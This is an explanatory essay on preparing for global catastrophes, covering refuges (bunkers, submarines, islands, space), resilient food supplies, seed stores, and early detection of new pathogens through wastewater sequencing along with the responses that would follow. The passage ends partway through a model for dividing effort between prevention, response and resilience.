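Building refuges is one way to spread people among self-supporting places. A refuge is a place or community isolated and supplied well enough to survive a global catastrophe and help rebuild afterwards. Researchers have proposed refuges underground, in submarines, on islands and in space. Even a large island would hold only a small part of humanity, so other researchers have studied how to feed the billions of people outside refuges.

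### Five routes to extinction

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) sorts disasters into five classes by what would kill the last survivors. Planners can apply these classes even to a disaster nobody has imagined, because the classes do not depend on what started it.

| Class | Route to extinction | Example | When a refuge could help |
|---|---|---|---|
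| Ubiquity risk | The harm is everywhere people could live | A lethal toxin spreads through the whole atmosphere | If it is sealed against the harm |
| Vector risk | People carry the harm wherever they go | A deadly disease spreads before symptoms appear | If its occupants were isolated beforehand |
| Agency risk | Someone deliberately tries to reach everyone | A hostile AI hunts down survivors | If the attacker cannot find it or break in |
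| Habitat risk | The environment stops supporting human life | Dust from an asteroid impact ruins harvests for years | If its supplies outlast the damage |
| Capability risk | Society permanently loses an ability it needs | Civilisation collapses and a later disaster kills the survivors | If it preserves the ability and can pass it on |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend shelters mainly against vector and habitat risks. Agency risks are especially difficult because an attacker can anticipate the survivors' plans. The same trigger can also lead to different outcomes. A nuclear war might darken the sky until people starved, or destroy industry and leave the survivors unable to withstand a later disaster. Stored food would help people through the darkness but would do little to restore industry.

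### Shelters with people already inside

During the Cold War, many governments built bunkers for people to enter after a warning. Switzerland's communal bunkers have room for the whole population and hold four and a half months of food, according to Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*

Jebari proposes underground shelters that would always be occupied, because a disease might spread for weeks before anyone noticed, and someone fleeing to an ordinary bunker could carry it inside. About 150 people aged 18 to 40 would live in each shelter for roughly a year. The government would draft them at random, as American courts select jurors, and quarantine each new group for at least a few weeks.

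A shelter is vulnerable when its occupants change. If a disease spread undetected for three months, a shelter that replaced its occupants once a year would have a one-in-four chance of admitting newcomers during that time, and a short quarantine might not reveal the infection. Four shelters that changed occupants in different seasons would be much safer as a group, since only one of them would admit anyone in those three months.

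Each shelter would be far from cities and able to support its occupants for at least a few decades. They would grow crops without soil, keep fish and get electricity from a small nuclear reactor. Jebari compares the cost with that of a large American submarine, about 2 billion dollars, and notes that even ten times as much would be far less than the price of a Moon colony. The comparison is loose because submarines don't produce their own food. Deep shelters also have trouble removing heat from their machinery. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2015) suggests carrying the heat away through networks of pipes, or building in ice or near running groundwater.

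The occupants' behaviour may be harder to engineer. Jebari would let them seal the doors from inside, and he considers a temporary automatic lock triggered by a signal such as a crash in world share prices. Without it, people with families outside might open the doors too soon. He admits that nobody knows enough about how people would react. In the early 1990s, eight volunteers lived in Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona, where food and oxygen ran short. They suffered from depression and split into factions, even though they were free to leave.

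### Submarines

*Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (Turchin and Green, 2017) argues that nuclear submarines already do much of what a refuge must do. They make oxygen and fresh water from seawater, lose heat easily to the water, and can hide or move away from danger. The ocean would also dilute radioactive fallout.

The cheapest version would use submarines already on patrol. Turchin and Green estimate that navies could add seeds, tools, books and more female crew members for $1 million to $100 million. For up to about $1 billion, a navy could instead convert an old missile submarine into a full-time refuge. Each American Ohio-class submarine was built to carry 24 missiles weighing 59 tons apiece. The same weight of supplies would last the crew of 155 for five years at 5 kilograms per person per day.

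Machinery might not last that long, because submarines need dockyards to remove corrosion and replace worn parts. Turchin and Green think one could remain usable for about five years at most without an overhaul. They give very rough prices for new vessels, at 2 billion dollars for one purpose-built refuge but 100 billion for a fleet of ten. They guess that submarines would give humanity a 1 to 10 per cent chance of survival, depending on the catastrophe, and call refuges a "Plan B" behind prevention.

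### Islands with millions of people

An island state could preserve far more people and skills than a shelter. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, compared 20 sovereign island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders. They used published data on nine aspects of each country's location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, followed closely by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the others well behind. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, again ranked Australia first, with a score of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The order depends on how much weight each measure gets, a question they left for further research in their 2020 paper.

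Covid-19 was a mild test of refuges. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on which places could withstand a global catastrophe, reports that islands had 64.8 more deaths per 100,000 people than normal, compared with 194.3 more elsewhere. In 2020 and 2021, places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 than normal, while other places had 166.5 more.

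Islands can close their borders more easily, but China and Western Australia, which have land borders, also limited the virus for long periods. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges* discusses both and notes that China later struggled to contain the Omicron variant.

Closing its borders does not protect a country from reduced sunlight or a failed power grid. Jehn and colleagues found no country that resists every kind of global catastrophe. Australia withstands the widest range, but it depends on trade, and its alliance with the United States might make it a target in a nuclear war. New Zealand has active volcanoes and little industry. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* cites models in which New Zealand's crop yields fall by 8 to 61 per cent, depending on the severity of a nuclear winter.

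Protection against one catastrophe can increase the danger from another. Isolated countries can keep disease out more easily, but many lack the factories to replace imported fuel and medicine. A country with advanced technology has more ways to avoid collapse but would suffer more from a long power cut.

Australia's lead is also less certain than the repeated rankings suggest. In their review, Jehn and colleagues counted how often the literature named a country as resilient and added their own inferences, so a more heavily studied country could score higher. Matt Boyd co-wrote the review and both island rankings, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

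### Food without normal sunlight

Most survivors of a global catastrophe would be outside any refuge and would soon need food. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) reports that the world has only about six months of food in store. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, who co-wrote the review, started this field with a book in 2014. Denkenberger works with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to produce food after a catastrophe.

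In the worst year of a severe nuclear winter, harvests of staple crops might fall by about 90 per cent. The quickest remedy would be to stop using edible crops for animal feed and biofuel. Farm animals eat 36 per cent of the calories in the world's crops, and a further 9 per cent go to biofuel and other uses. A chicken eats about eight calories for every one it provides as food, and cattle eat more than 30. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that redirecting crops, rationing food, managing stocks well and wasting less could raise the food supply from 15 to 51 per cent of what people need.

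Resilient foods would have to make up the rest. These are foods that people could produce in large quantities with scarce resources, starting before the stores ran out. Candidates include seaweed, cold-tolerant crops moved to warmer regions, greenhouse vegetables, and meat and milk from grazing animals. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* concludes that cheap resilient foods could technically provide adequate diets, with no life-threatening deficiencies. This conclusion assumes a fast and well-organised response, for which governments have made little preparation.

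Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, considers an even harder case, in which every crop dies at once, fishing is impossible and the United States must feed itself without trade. American food reserves are lowest in September, before the maize and soya harvests. They would last 21 to 22 months from then if people ate an average of 2,100 calories a day, wasted less food and stopped feeding crops to animals. They would last almost 70 months if the crops died in December.

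Before the stored food ran out, companies would have to build factories that grow edible bacteria on natural gas, a process they already use to make animal feed. Building enough factories to feed the whole US population would cost about 530 billion dollars, or roughly 1,600 dollars per person. They would use about 16 per cent of the country's annual gas production and 6 per cent of its electricity. Growing the same calories indoors under lamps would take nearly seven times as much electricity as the country generates.

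Wood could provide some extra time. If Americans converted their ethanol plants, breweries and paper mills, they could turn wood into enough sugar for about half the country's calories over a year. Richards expects that many sites would be unsuitable and counts on only about three months' worth. The report concludes that the United States could probably build enough bacteria plants in time, though a September disaster would leave little room for error. The bacteria would not be a complete diet, so people would also need other foods or supplements.

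This plan depends on working industry. If a catastrophe destroyed infrastructure but did not block sunlight, crops would still grow, but yields would be lower. García Martínez and colleagues cite yield losses of 35 per cent for rice, 37 for wheat, 41 for soya and 48 for maize without artificial fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. A full-scale nuclear war could both block sunlight and destroy industry. For such cases, *Nonindustrial pretreatment and enzymes can yield sufficient calories from lignocellulosic biomass* explores how people could turn plant fibre into food without factories.

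Scientists still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, a study of farming in and around cities, acknowledges that one might not happen at all. But resilient foods would also help after other disasters that ruined harvests, such as an unknown crop disease.

### Seeds and records

Survivors will need seeds to farm again. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside a mountain on a Norwegian island in the Arctic, stores duplicates from gene banks around the world. In 2015, researchers who had lost access to their collection near Aleppo, Syria, withdrew some of their duplicates and grew new stocks. The vault works as a backup for a regional loss while aircraft and ships still run, but few survivors could reach it after a global collapse. Jehn and colleagues mention the vault alongside the Panama Canal and GPS as infrastructure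 that countries rely on but cannot easily repair from their own territory. Smaller collections in many places would be easier to use, and they could include varieties that tolerate cold.

Jebari would also store practical manuals in each shelter, along with a database of as much science, technology and culture as possible. These would be cheap to copy, but it is less clear whether a small group could use them, because most modern techniques depend on materials and parts that other specialists make.

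### Settlements in space

A settlement on the Moon or Mars could outlast a disaster that affected the whole Earth, but only if it could make everything it needed, including medicines and computer chips.

Jebari bases his cost estimate for a colony of 80 people on a 2009 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. In that study, a lunar base for four people would cost about 35 billion dollars to establish and 7.35 billion a year to run. Jebari multiplies both figures by 20, which gives 700 billion dollars to establish the colony and about 150 billion a year to run it.

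Jebari has no evidence that cost rises in proportion to population. Eighty colonists could share a landing site, a power station and the cost of designing everything, so each extra person might add less to the total. But the original estimate, which was for four visitors, left out the cost of developing a lander and the industry that an independent colony would need. He thinks the true cost might be two or three times higher, plus an unknown sum for that industry.

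Later figures are not much more helpful. Turchin and Green guessed that space refuges would cost more than a trillion dollars, since the International Space Station had cost over 100 billion and could support only six people for three months without new supplies. In 2021, NASA's inspector general projected that Artemis, the agency's programme to return astronauts to the Moon, would cost 93 billion dollars by the end of the 2025 financial year. The programme had not landed anyone there by then. Reusable rockets may make transport much cheaper, but the largest unknown is how many people and factories a settlement would need to be self-sufficient. Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, has proposed moving a million people to Mars as a backup for humanity, compared with the 80 in Jebari's colony.

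Biology may also be an obstacle. Nobody knows whether children could develop normally on the Moon, where gravity is a sixth of the Earth's, or on Mars, where it is about a third.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that settlements on other planets could eventually protect people from ubiquity risks, which would defeat most refuges on Earth. A burst of gamma rays from a distant star would reach Mars too, but much of the harm on Earth would come from damage to the ozone layer, which a sealed settlement would not need. An intelligent enemy, however, could follow people into space. For the next few decades, shelters on Earth are the better investment. At 20 billion dollars each, Jebari's higher figure, 35 shelters would cost as much as his Moon colony.

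### Would new refuges add anything?

Beckstead, a philosopher then at Oxford, describes building a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will occur, that the people in the refuge will survive it, and that they will be able to help civilisation recover when nobody outside could. He thinks all three would rarely be true together. Some catastrophes, such as an attack by a hostile AI, are "overkill" and would kill the people in the refuge too. Others are "underkill" and would leave so many survivors outside that the refuge would hardly matter.

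Humanity also has refuges that nobody built for this purpose. American nuclear submarines carry crews of more than 100 and can stay submerged for over 90 days. Governments and private buyers have bunkers. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples know how to live without modern technology, and a pandemic would be unlikely to reach them all unless someone deliberately spread it to them. A new refuge would therefore be useful only if it saved people in a catastrophe that killed all of these groups, or helped recovery in a way that they could not.

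Each of these groups has a weakness. Submarines must return for food, and the bunkers that Beckstead examined generally hold enough for about a year at most. People would enter most of these bunkers only after a warning, which might come too late. Uncontacted peoples have no special protection from radiation or a darkened sky, and Beckstead accepts that they might be less likely than others to rebuild an industrial society.

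Turchin and Green reply that Beckstead underestimates radioactive contamination and engineered pandemics, in which attackers might release several diseases at once. They add that a refuge could be useful even if many people survived elsewhere, because its organised and well-equipped crew could bring scattered survivors together. But they accept that catastrophes in which a refuge could prevent extinction would be rare. Using asteroids as a rough guide, they estimate that about 97 per cent of large impacts would be too small to cause extinction even without a submarine refuge, 3 per cent would be of a size where a refuge could prevent it, and 0.1 per cent would kill everyone even with one.

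Jebari argues for building shelters mainly as protection against catastrophes that nobody has foreseen. Beckstead answers that if refuges would seldom be decisive in the catastrophes people have thought of, they would probably seldom be decisive in others. This is a reasonable starting assumption but a weak inference, because his list contains about 15 scenarios that earlier writers had found worth discussing, which is far from a random sample of possible disasters. Refuges could be decisive in a larger or smaller share of the catastrophes nobody has thought of.

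His argument about priorities is stronger. He concedes that refuges might provide isolation and coordination that nothing else does. If a famine left enough food for only some people to survive, for example, a hidden refuge could keep its share while people outside fought over the rest or divided it too thinly. But he suspects that better biosecurity, nuclear security and emergency food production would do more to prevent a permanent collapse. Emergency food has a clear advantage over a new shelter because it could save billions of people in catastrophes that came nowhere near extinction. The cheapest refuge measures, such as putting seeds and tools on submarines already at sea, may still be worthwhile.

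### How many survivors are enough

Ecologists often use a "50/500" rule, which Turchin and Green apply to people. A population needs at least 50 breeding members to avoid severe inbreeding in the short term and at least 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt over the long term. The total population must be larger, because children and older people do not count as breeding members. Genetic studies suggest that only about 70 people founded the populations of the Americas and Polynesia, which would mean small groups can succeed.

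Some inbreeding is tolerable. Turchin and Green cite studies in which birth defects were 1.3 to 1.6 times as common among the children of first cousins, which would raise the usual rate of 3 per cent to between 4 and 5 per cent. A refuge could also store frozen embryos from a wide range of people, if it had doctors who could use them. One crew of 150 might therefore be enough to repopulate the Earth, but a single accident could leave it too small.

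Most catastrophes would probably leave far more survivors than that. Beckstead thinks it extremely likely that more than one person in 10,000 would survive a social collapse, and one in 10,000 of today's population is about 800,000 people. The survivors' difficulty would be losing the division of labour that modern life depends on.

### Whether industry would return

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Beckstead quotes, argues that a very small population would have to go through its ancestors' stages of development again. A hundred people could not run an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one. Their machines would soon break, and their books would describe techniques they could not use. Hanson therefore suggests stocking a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with the tools they find useful. Beckstead replies that many farmers and hunters would survive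 outside refuges anyway. His reply is convincing if hundreds of thousands of people survive, but not if the only survivors are in the refuge.

Fuel could be a more lasting obstacle. Earlier generations have taken much of the coal and oil that simple tools can reach, and Jebari warns that industry might be hard to restart without these fuels. He proposes equipping shelters with solar panels and other machinery that survivors could set up quickly. But panels wear out within decades, so survivors would have to learn to make new ones or rely on wood, wind and falling water.

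Metals are less of a problem. Miners have used up many of the richest ores, but much of the refined metal is still in buildings, vehicles and machines. Beckstead notes that most catastrophes would leave houses, farms, streets and mines in place, even if power stations and factories stopped working. Survivors could collect copper wire and steel beams for generations.

Industry may also have arisen only through an unusual combination of circumstances. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that it depended on particular European habits of combining science with practical work and might never have appeared anywhere without them. If he is right, a population could survive for thousands of years without rebuilding industry. But survivors would know that engines, vaccines and electric light are possible, which the original inventors had to discover.

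A 2015 post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell gives a highly uncertain guess that full recovery from a global catastrophe is significantly more likely than not. Past collapses provide little evidence about this, because other civilisations continued elsewhere, and no earlier civilisation had used up as much of its easily reached fuel as ours has.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also treat recovery from collapse as an open question. They argue that if a collapse would often be permanent, humanity should invest more in resilience, including stores and refuges that preserve industrial skills. If survivors would nearly always recover, humanity should concentrate on the disasters most likely to leave no survivors.

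## Detecting and answering a threat nobody has named

A refuge helps after a catastrophe has spread around the world. Stopping the catastrophe while it was still small would save far more people, and may be possible even if nobody foresaw it. To do this, a society would watch for early signs of harm from any cause and keep the means to quickly develop a response to the specific threat. Such measures are called threat-agnostic because they work without anyone predicting which threat will appear or when.

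This approach combines elements of anticipation and resilience. People develop a countermeasure to a particular hazard, but they identify the hazard only after it has begun to do damage. They rely on laboratories, factories and skills that were not meant for any particular emergency. Most of the practical work concerns infectious disease. An epidemic starts with a few people and grows, which leaves some time to respond.

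### How the immune system meets a new germ

Humans and most other vertebrates have an adaptive immune system, which can respond to germs that neither the individual nor its ancestors ever met. It relies on two types of white blood cell, B cells and T cells. As each cell develops, it cuts and rejoins segments of its receptor genes at random, which gives it receptors of one particular shape. This process could produce far more shapes than the body has cells.

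The body then tests the new cells against its own tissue, and most of those that bind strongly to it die or change their receptors. Almost none of the survivors will ever encounter anything their receptors fit. For a typical new germ, between one in a million and one in 100,000 T cells has a suitable receptor.

When one of these cells meets its target, it multiplies. A cell that divides every 12 hours has more than 16,000 descendants after a week. B cells also mutate their receptor genes as they multiply, and the cells that bind the germ best are the most likely to survive. The body can therefore start with a crude match and improve it. Some cells remain for years as memory cells, which respond faster if the same germ returns.

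Defence by random receptors is slow against a new germ and sometimes harms the body itself. A first infection usually takes a week or two to produce large amounts of effective antibody, and a fast germ can kill sooner. Until then the body depends on cruder defences, such as skin, mucus, fever and cells that attack anything with features common to many microbes. Random receptors also sometimes fit the body's own tissue, and testing does not remove all of them. About one person in ten in Britain has an autoimmune disease, such as type 1 diabetes. The body limits these mistakes by normally requiring a T cell to receive a second signal before it multiplies. Other cells provide this signal mainly when there is infection or damage.

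A society could organise its defences like the immune system, with broad barriers that work immediately, detection that doesn't depend on a list of known threats, and fast production of a response specific to the threat. But natural selection refined the immune system over hundreds of millions of years, through countless deaths, while a society facing a global catastrophe might get only one attempt.

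### Reading everything in the sewage

PCR, the standard laboratory test for a virus, copies a stretch of genetic material that the test's designer chose in advance. It is cheap and sensitive, but it detects only what it was designed to find. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* gives the example of a new lineage of mpox, a disease related to smallpox. An outbreak began in September 2023, scientists identified the lineage in January 2024, and the first validated PCR test for it appeared that August.

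Metagenomic sequencing instead reads short fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software works out which organisms they came from. Sewage is a useful sample because it covers a whole city, including people who never see a doctor. But *Sequencing the wastewater virome* explains that most of the genetic material in sewage comes from bacteria, and that most of the viruses infect bacteria or plants. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, reports that viruses that infect humans account for roughly one sequence in 10,000.

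Analysts can compare each sequence with those of known viruses, and would recognise a new coronavirus by its resemblance to old ones. A virus unlike anything in the database would be harder to recognise, but they might detect it by its growth. Early in an epidemic, infections multiply by a roughly constant factor each week, and so does the virus's share of the sewage. If a fragment makes up one, two, four and then eight parts per billion of successive weekly samples, it deserves investigation even if nobody knows what it is.

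The Nucleic Acid Observatory, an American group now called SecureBio Detection, tried this on 84 billion pairs of sequences from one city. The group's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) reports that the search found growing sequences and organisms, but that so many short sequences were growing exponentially that the team could not assemble them into longer ones at scale. The team turned to methods it could put into service sooner, which left the most general kind of search the least developed.

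Another method looks for sequences that show signs of genetic engineering. It has detected a harmless engineered virus from vaccine development near a sampling site, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*.

Samples from patients contain much more of the virus. Cooke, in *Preparing for the unknown*, recommends wider use of untargeted sequencing in hospitals, where doctors have begun to use it for travellers who return to Britain with a fever. Wider use would help with diagnosis and could also reveal new diseases. But untargeted sequencing is still less sensitive than PCR, and *Unveiling pathogens and contaminants* concludes that it cannot yet replace PCR for detection. Testing patients also misses anyone who does not feel ill.

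### What early detection costs

In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated how much sequencing a city would need to detect a virus early. They compared the amount of each virus in published sewage data with the number of people infected at the time. They counted a virus as detected once analysts had collected 100 sequences from it. The table gives the yearly cost of monitoring one site well enough to detect a virus by the time it has infected a given share of the population.

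| Source of sewage data | Norovirus, 1% infected | Norovirus, 0.01% | Covid-19 virus, 1% | Covid-19 virus, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | $86,800 | $144,000 | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Southern California | $52,200 | $141,000 | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| Ohio | $141,000 | $5.91 million | $11.8 million | over $1 billion |

Norovirus is cheaper to detect because it spreads through faeces. The differences between places are much larger than the researchers could explain with infection rates, so laboratory methods and the sewers must also matter a great deal. Even in the Bay Area data, a laboratory would have to read about 430 million sequences a week to detect the Covid-19 virus at 1 per cent.

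Laboratories can cut the cost by using probes that pull out chosen viruses before sequencing. Detecting the Covid-19 virus at 0.01 per cent would then cost $69,100 a year in the Bay Area and $287,000 in Southern California. But Grimm and colleagues warn that the probes may make unexpected viruses harder to detect.

Aircraft sewage may avoid this trade-off. McLaren and colleagues compared samples from Boston's airport and a nearby treatment plant on four days in December 2023 and found that human viruses were typically about 13 times as concentrated in the airport samples. If one person in 1,000 were infected with the Covid-19 virus, the sequencing needed to detect it would cost about $75 with airport samples, compared with $1,000 with treatment-plant samples. But fewer people contribute to each airport sample, so a rare infection is easier to miss.

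IFP, an American think tank, proposes a national detection system costing up to 100 million dollars a year. Part of it, at a cost of 44 million dollars, would collect nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports. According to simulations, the swabs should reveal a new respiratory disease before it had infected 0.015 per cent of air travellers, but nobody has built the system.

The largest existing network, CASPER, is a coalition of American laboratories that includes SecureBio. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) presents 1,206 samples from 27 sites. SecureBio (2026) reports that CASPER had detected measles 21 times by March 2026, the first time from a single case among more than a million people. Nobody has counted the cases the network missed, SecureBio adds, so its sensitivity is unknown. Lungfish's *2025 annual report* (2026) describes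 finding measles in the sewage of two states before doctors had reported any cases there. These results are encouraging, but finding a familiar virus such as measles is easier than recognising a new one.

Britain is expanding its own programme, PRISM, with a grant of 3 million pounds, according to UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026).

### The race between spread and response

Suppose infections double every three days, roughly as Covid-19 cases did in many European countries in March 2020. A system that detects the disease when one person in 100,000 has been infected, instead of one in 1,000, gains about 20 days, because a hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100).

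The time available for a response is

days available = T × log₂(L / D)

where T is the doubling time in days, D is the share of people infected at detection, and L is the share at which a response would come too late. The table sets L at 10 per cent.

| Doubling time | Detected at 1 in 1,000 | Detected at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 20 days | 40 days |
| 5 days | 33 days | 66 days |
| 10 days | 66 days | 133 days |
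| 20 days | 133 days | 266 days |

Halving D gives one more doubling time of warning but requires twice as many sequences, so the 20 extra days of warning in the example would take about 100 times as much sequencing. In the Bay Area data, the cost rises only about 14-fold, partly because sequencing is cheaper in bulk.

Delays after sampling also give an outbreak time to grow. SecureBio's fastest result so far reached a health official seven days after the sample was collected. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows about fivefold in that time. SecureBio sees a way to cut the delay to five days and, with much more money, to three, in which time the outbreak would only double.

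The table also shows why detection is not enough. A vaccine that took 100 days would arrive too late in every row with a doubling time of five days or less. Lengthening the doubling time from three days to ten would give health officials 93 more days after an early detection, far more than any plausible improvement in sequencing could. They therefore need ways to slow a disease before they know much about it.

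### Slowing a disease before anyone understands it

A respirator is a tightly fitting mask with a filter that stops small particles, whatever they carry. The common N95 type must filter at least 95 per cent of test particles, though air leaks around the edges if it fits badly. Respirators are especially valuable for people who run hospitals, power stations and water supplies, because everyone else depends on their work. Respirators have to be available on the first day, so somebody must buy them in advance and replace those that decay in storage.

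Filters and ventilation remove particles from indoor air. In a room where the air mixes well, the concentration of particles is inversely proportional to how fast clean air arrives. If ventilation supplies two roomfuls an hour and a portable filter adds four, the concentration falls to a third. Cleaning the room's air does little to protect someone standing face to face with an infected person.

Ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of microbes. Conventional germicidal lamps can injure skin and eyes, so installers usually direct them at the air near the ceiling. During a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13 per cent of susceptible children in Pennsylvania classrooms with such lamps caught the disease, compared with about 54 per cent in those without. Later school trials found much less benefit, possibly because the children also mixed outside school. Newer "far-UVC" lamps use a shorter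 wavelength that hardly penetrates living skin, so they can shine on occupied parts of a room. They also produce some ozone, an irritant, and researchers have little evidence yet on how many infections they prevent in daily life.

Several partial measures can together be enough to shrink an outbreak. If each infected person infects 2.5 others, and two independent measures each prevent 40 per cent of transmissions, the number falls to 2.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.9, so each generation of infections is smaller than the last. Real effects may be weaker because people do not always comply. In a trial covering 600 villages in Bangladesh during Covid-19, a campaign raised proper mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by only about 9 per cent.

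Clean air helps against airborne diseases whichever germ causes them, but it would not stop a disease that spreads through food, water, sex or mosquitoes. Airborne diseases are a sensible priority, because people can avoid suspect food more easily than they can avoid breathing the air around them.

### Vaccines within 100 days

A vaccine platform is a standard way of making vaccines that manufacturers can adapt to a new disease. An mRNA vaccine, for example, contains genetic instructions for making one protein from the germ. To target a different germ, the manufacturer changes the instructions and keeps most of the production process. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised an mRNA vaccine 326 days later. Designing the vaccine took days, and testing and manufacturing took most of the remaining time.

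The 100 Days Mission, which began in 2021, aims to cut the delay to 100 days from when authorities identify a pandemic threat. By then there should be accurate rapid tests, a first set of treatments, and a vaccine ready for production at scale. Vaccinating billions of people would take many more months.

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concludes that the 100-day target is still out of reach in many areas. Only three vaccine candidates for its priority diseases moved to a later stage of testing between its last two assessments. Treatments are in the worst position, with few candidates and the steepest cuts. The Secretariat, whose mandate ends in 2027, finds that nobody has adequately tested the arrangements for launching a rapid response.

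In the 2024 financial year, research funding fell by 18 per cent for Covid-19 and by 29 per cent for the other priority diseases. But spending on platforms and other technologies that could help against many diseases, including unknown ones, rose by 150 million dollars, or 21 per cent. Such research is more useful against an unforeseen disease. In August 2025, the American government agency BARDA cancelled 22 mRNA projects worth up to 500 million dollars. The United States had been the largest funder of platforms for tests, treatments and vaccines alike, so a change of policy in one country could weaken all three, which engineers would call a common-cause failure.

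Private money may replace some of what governments have withdrawn. In 2026 the resilience programme of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the AI company OpenAI, prioritised measures that work against any pathogen. Zaremba explains in *AI 时代的韧性* ("Resilience in the Age of AI") that AI could help malicious people create many different biological threats, so preparing for only one would not be enough. The programme covers early detection, protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures. It was finalising more than 130 million dollars in grants, but that sum also covers cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people.

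OpenAI has an interest in presenting the dangers of AI as manageable, but others share the concern. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Even a well-funded vaccine platform may fail, because designers still have to find a part of the germ that the immune system can attack effectively. Researchers have tried to do this for HIV for about four decades without producing a licensed vaccine.

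### False alarms

A system that looks for anything unusual will raise many false alarms. If a network samples 27 sites every week and each sample has a 1 per cent chance of triggering a false alarm, it will produce about 14 false alarms a year. If a pandemic begins once every 30 years, officials will see roughly 420 false alarms for each true one, and they will probably have stopped paying attention to alarms before the true one comes.

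A second test can solve most of this problem. If it has the same error rate and its errors are independent of the first test's, the network produces a false alarm only about once in seven years. Independence is again hard to achieve, because contamination in a laboratory can affect both tests. By July 2025 the Nucleic Acid Observatory's search for engineered sequences had flagged 413 groups of sequences for human review. Most were software errors. Another 43 contained harmless engineered material, mainly contamination from other work in a partner's laboratory. SecureBio now uses AI models for the clear-cut cases, which has reduced the reviewers' work by about 80 per cent.

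Acting on a false alarm can cause harm. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine influenza at an army base in New Jersey, the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The vaccine caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis in which the immune system attacks the nerves, in about one in 100,000 of them.

Officials can reduce such losses by matching their actions to the strength of the evidence. A first alarm might justify only more sampling. A confirmed alarm might justify designing a test and a trial vaccine, and clear signs of spread might justify closing borders. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat similarly recommends agreeing in advance on what actions each trigger will start and how to end the response.

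Too much caution can also hide a real threat. In the early 1980s a NASA satellite recorded very low ozone levels over Antarctica, but software marked the values as possible errors. Scientists were still checking them in 1985 when a British team used ground measurements to report the ozone hole.

### Threats that outrun the response

Detection helps only if a hazard gives a signal before it has done most of its damage. Gamma rays from a distant star travel at the speed of light, so there would be no sign of a burst before it arrived. Sampling must also take place where the hazard appears. Testing American sewage cannot detect a disease spreading in a country without monitoring until travellers bring it to the United States.

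The hazard must also spread more slowly than people can respond. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, which was fast but too late for millions of computers. Staged releases, in which a company updates a few machines first and waits, would have limited the damage by slowing the spread.

Finally, the people and equipment needed for a response must still be working. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 killed about 8 per cent of Liberia's doctors, nurses and midwives. HIV is so dangerous partly because it destroys the T cells that coordinate a person's immune response. A long power cut would similarly stop the sequencing machines and vaccine factories that a society needs to respond.

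Slow, silent harms are in some ways a better target for detection because they leave more time, but people have less reason to look for them. HIV had spread among humans for decades before doctors described AIDS in 1981. Untargeted sequencing should be most useful against infections of this kind. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which environmental sampling detected outbreaks sooner than waiting for patients with symptoms or monitoring data from wearable sensors. Its lead over waiting for patients shrank when the disease spread very easily or caused symptoms in most people, because doctors would notice it quickly anyway.

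Sequencing cannot detect a hazard that contains no genetic material. Barron points out in *Scaling wastewater surveillance for global biosecurity* that sewage can also reveal chemicals, but an analyst would still need to know which of thousands of compounds was harmful. A more general method is to monitor the few effects that many hazards share, such as deaths, infertility and crop failures. An unusual number of deaths would reveal almost any lethal hazard, though only after it had killed people. The warning could come very late if the harm took years to appear. Asbestos typically causes cancer 20 to 50 years after exposure, so even perfect records of deaths would give no warning until a generation of workers had breathed it in.

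## Dividing effort between prevention, response and resilience

Money spent on detecting new threats can't also go towards food reserves or preventing disasters. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer a simple model for dividing the effort between three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from spreading worldwide, and resilience stops a worldwide catastrophe from killing everyone. Wildavsky used "resilience" more broadly and would have applied it to a fast response as well. The layers overlap in practice. A stock of respirators, for example, could slow an epidemic at first and later keep power station staff working in a pandemic.

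### One probability for each layer

For a given hazard and a given period, such as the rest of this century, the probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e

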